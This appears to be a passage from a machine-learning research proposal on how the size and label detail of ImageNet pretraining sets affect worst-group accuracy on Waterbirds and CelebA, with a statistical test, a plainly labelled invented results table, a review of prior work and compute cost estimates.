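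Five pretraining seeds per set would give an estimate of how much networks vary by chance. For each test image $i$, let $d_i$ be the share of the five networks from one pretraining set that classify it correctly, minus the share from the other set. For a group of $n$ images,

$$z = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean of the differences and $s_d$ their standard deviation. This accounts for the choice of test images but not the choice of seeds, so the final margin of error should come from resampling both. Because the worst group can change after retraining, the analysis should cover every group.

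The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, too few to detect effects of the expected size. When the backbones are frozen, the 1,387 blond men in the training set can serve as extra test images, because neither pretraining nor the refit has used them.

### An invented set of results

The figures below are invented. They show recovered worst-group accuracy for frozen backbones, averaged over seeds. We assume the differences discussed are larger than the margin of error.

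| Pretraining set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 81% | 74% |
| Small merged 21k | 80% | 74% |
| Small 21k | 82% | 75% |
| Merged 21k | 84% | 80% |
| Full 21k | 89% | 82% |
| Full 21k without added birds | 85% | 82% |
| Random removal of equal size | 88% | 82% |

On CelebA, the additional images add six or seven points and the finer labels add only one or two, so the number of images would explain most of the gain.

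Waterbirds is less simple because the effects of labels and images interact. Fine labels add two points with few images and five with many, so the interaction is three points. Recovered WGA rises by nine points from small merged 21k to full 21k. Labels alone account for two of those points and images alone for four, while the other three appear only when both change.

Removing the added birds lowers worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by three points more than the random removal does, and does not lower it on CelebA, as the matching explanation predicts. But the network pretrained without those birds still scores four points higher than the ImageNet-1k network, so matching birds cannot explain the whole gain.

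The three points lost by removing bird classes may be part of the five lost by removing fine labels, because removing bird classes also removes fine labels. The follow-up run, which gives all birds one label, would help test this. If it also scored about 85%, the missing bird labels would explain most of the loss. If it scored 89%, the network would need the bird photographs but not their separate labels.

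### Runs that already exist

Steiner and colleagues have released more than 50,000 vision transformers, including ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k networks trained with about equal computation. The ImageNet-21k network did significantly better in all three categories of a 19-task benchmark, although the difference was less clear on ImageNet-1k. This suggests that the larger dataset improves features even without extra computation, but the benchmark doesn't measure worst-group accuracy. Retraining the last layers of these public networks on Waterbirds would be a good first test because it would take little compute. Steiner and colleagues also tried 28 combinations of augmentation, regularization and weight decay, so comparing their checkpoints could show how much the training recipe affects worst-group accuracy.

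Hong and colleagues have already trained the closest equivalents to merged 21k, the ViT-Base networks with 2,281 and 519 classes. If they still have the weights, running DFR on these networks could directly test the effect of label detail.

Ridnik and colleagues offer public networks trained on ImageNet-21K-P, which leaves out the smallest classes. They also trained on the same images with different labels. Their "semantic softmax" gives the network a separate classification task for each of 11 levels of the WordNet tree, so it also learns the broader classes each photograph belongs to. Networks trained this way did better on later tasks than networks trained on the original single labels. Applying DFR to both kinds of network would show whether adding consistent broad labels helps, but not whether fine labels are necessary.

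For removing classes, the best precedent is Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*. They trained 7,540 ResNet-18s, each on a random half of the ImageNet-1k classes, and measured the influence of a class $C$ on a test image $t$ as

$$\text{Infl}(C \to t) = E[f(t) \mid C \text{ included}] - E[f(t) \mid C \text{ left out}]$$

where $f(t)$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The most helpful classes were usually related to the new task. For the birds in CIFAR-10, they included "ostrich" and "bustard". Removing the most helpful classes from pretraining reduced accuracy with frozen weights much more than removing random ones, and this held for their other test sets too, including Birdsnap, which has 500 bird species.

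This is good evidence that the subjects of the classes can matter to a refitted last layer. But Jain and colleagues chose the classes for their measured influence, so the experiment differs from removing all birds. They also pretrained networks only on classes that WordNet relates to the new task. Accuracy fell from 38.4% to 26.7% on Birdsnap but rose from 83.4% to 87.2% on a set of cat and dog breeds. ImageNet-1k has 120 dog breeds but only 59 kinds of bird, so pretraining on related classes alone may be enough only when there are many of them.

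| Run | Closest existing work | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k and full 21k, equal computation | Public networks from Steiner and colleagues | Recovered WGA |
| Merged 21k | Hong and colleagues | Recovered WGA, more seeds |
| Small 21k | Smaller ImageNet-1k subsets from Zhang and colleagues and Ramanujan and colleagues | The run itself |
| Small merged 21k | Merged ImageNet-1k labels from Ramanujan and colleagues | The run itself |
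| Added birds removed | Influential ImageNet-1k classes removed by Jain and colleagues | The run itself |
| Added people removed | The 2021 release, in part | A matched random removal, recovered WGA |
| Added scenery removed | General class removals by Jain and colleagues | The run itself |

### Cost

Ridnik and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at about 5,000 images per second on eight V100 GPUs. At that speed, 94,000 steps take about 21 hours, or 171 GPU-hours. ViT-Base needs roughly four times as much computation per image. If it trains proportionally slower, one run takes about 680 GPU-hours, or three and a half days on the same machine.

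Training on eleven pretraining sets with five seeds each would take 55 runs and about 38,000 V100-hours. Repeating ImageNet-1k and full ImageNet-21k with a second recipe would add ten runs and about 7,000 hours. These estimates exclude failed runs and fine-tuning, and newer processors would need fewer hours. For comparison, Jain and colleagues' 7,540 small networks took about half an hour each, or 3,800 hours in total.

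Testing the public checkpoints first could reduce the computation needed for the 55 runs. Steiner and colleagues' networks come in four sizes, and ViT-Small needs only about a quarter of ViT-Base's computation. If retraining the last layers of the ViT-Small networks shows a clear gain from ImageNet-21k, the 55 runs could use ViT-Small and would take about 10,000 V100-hours.
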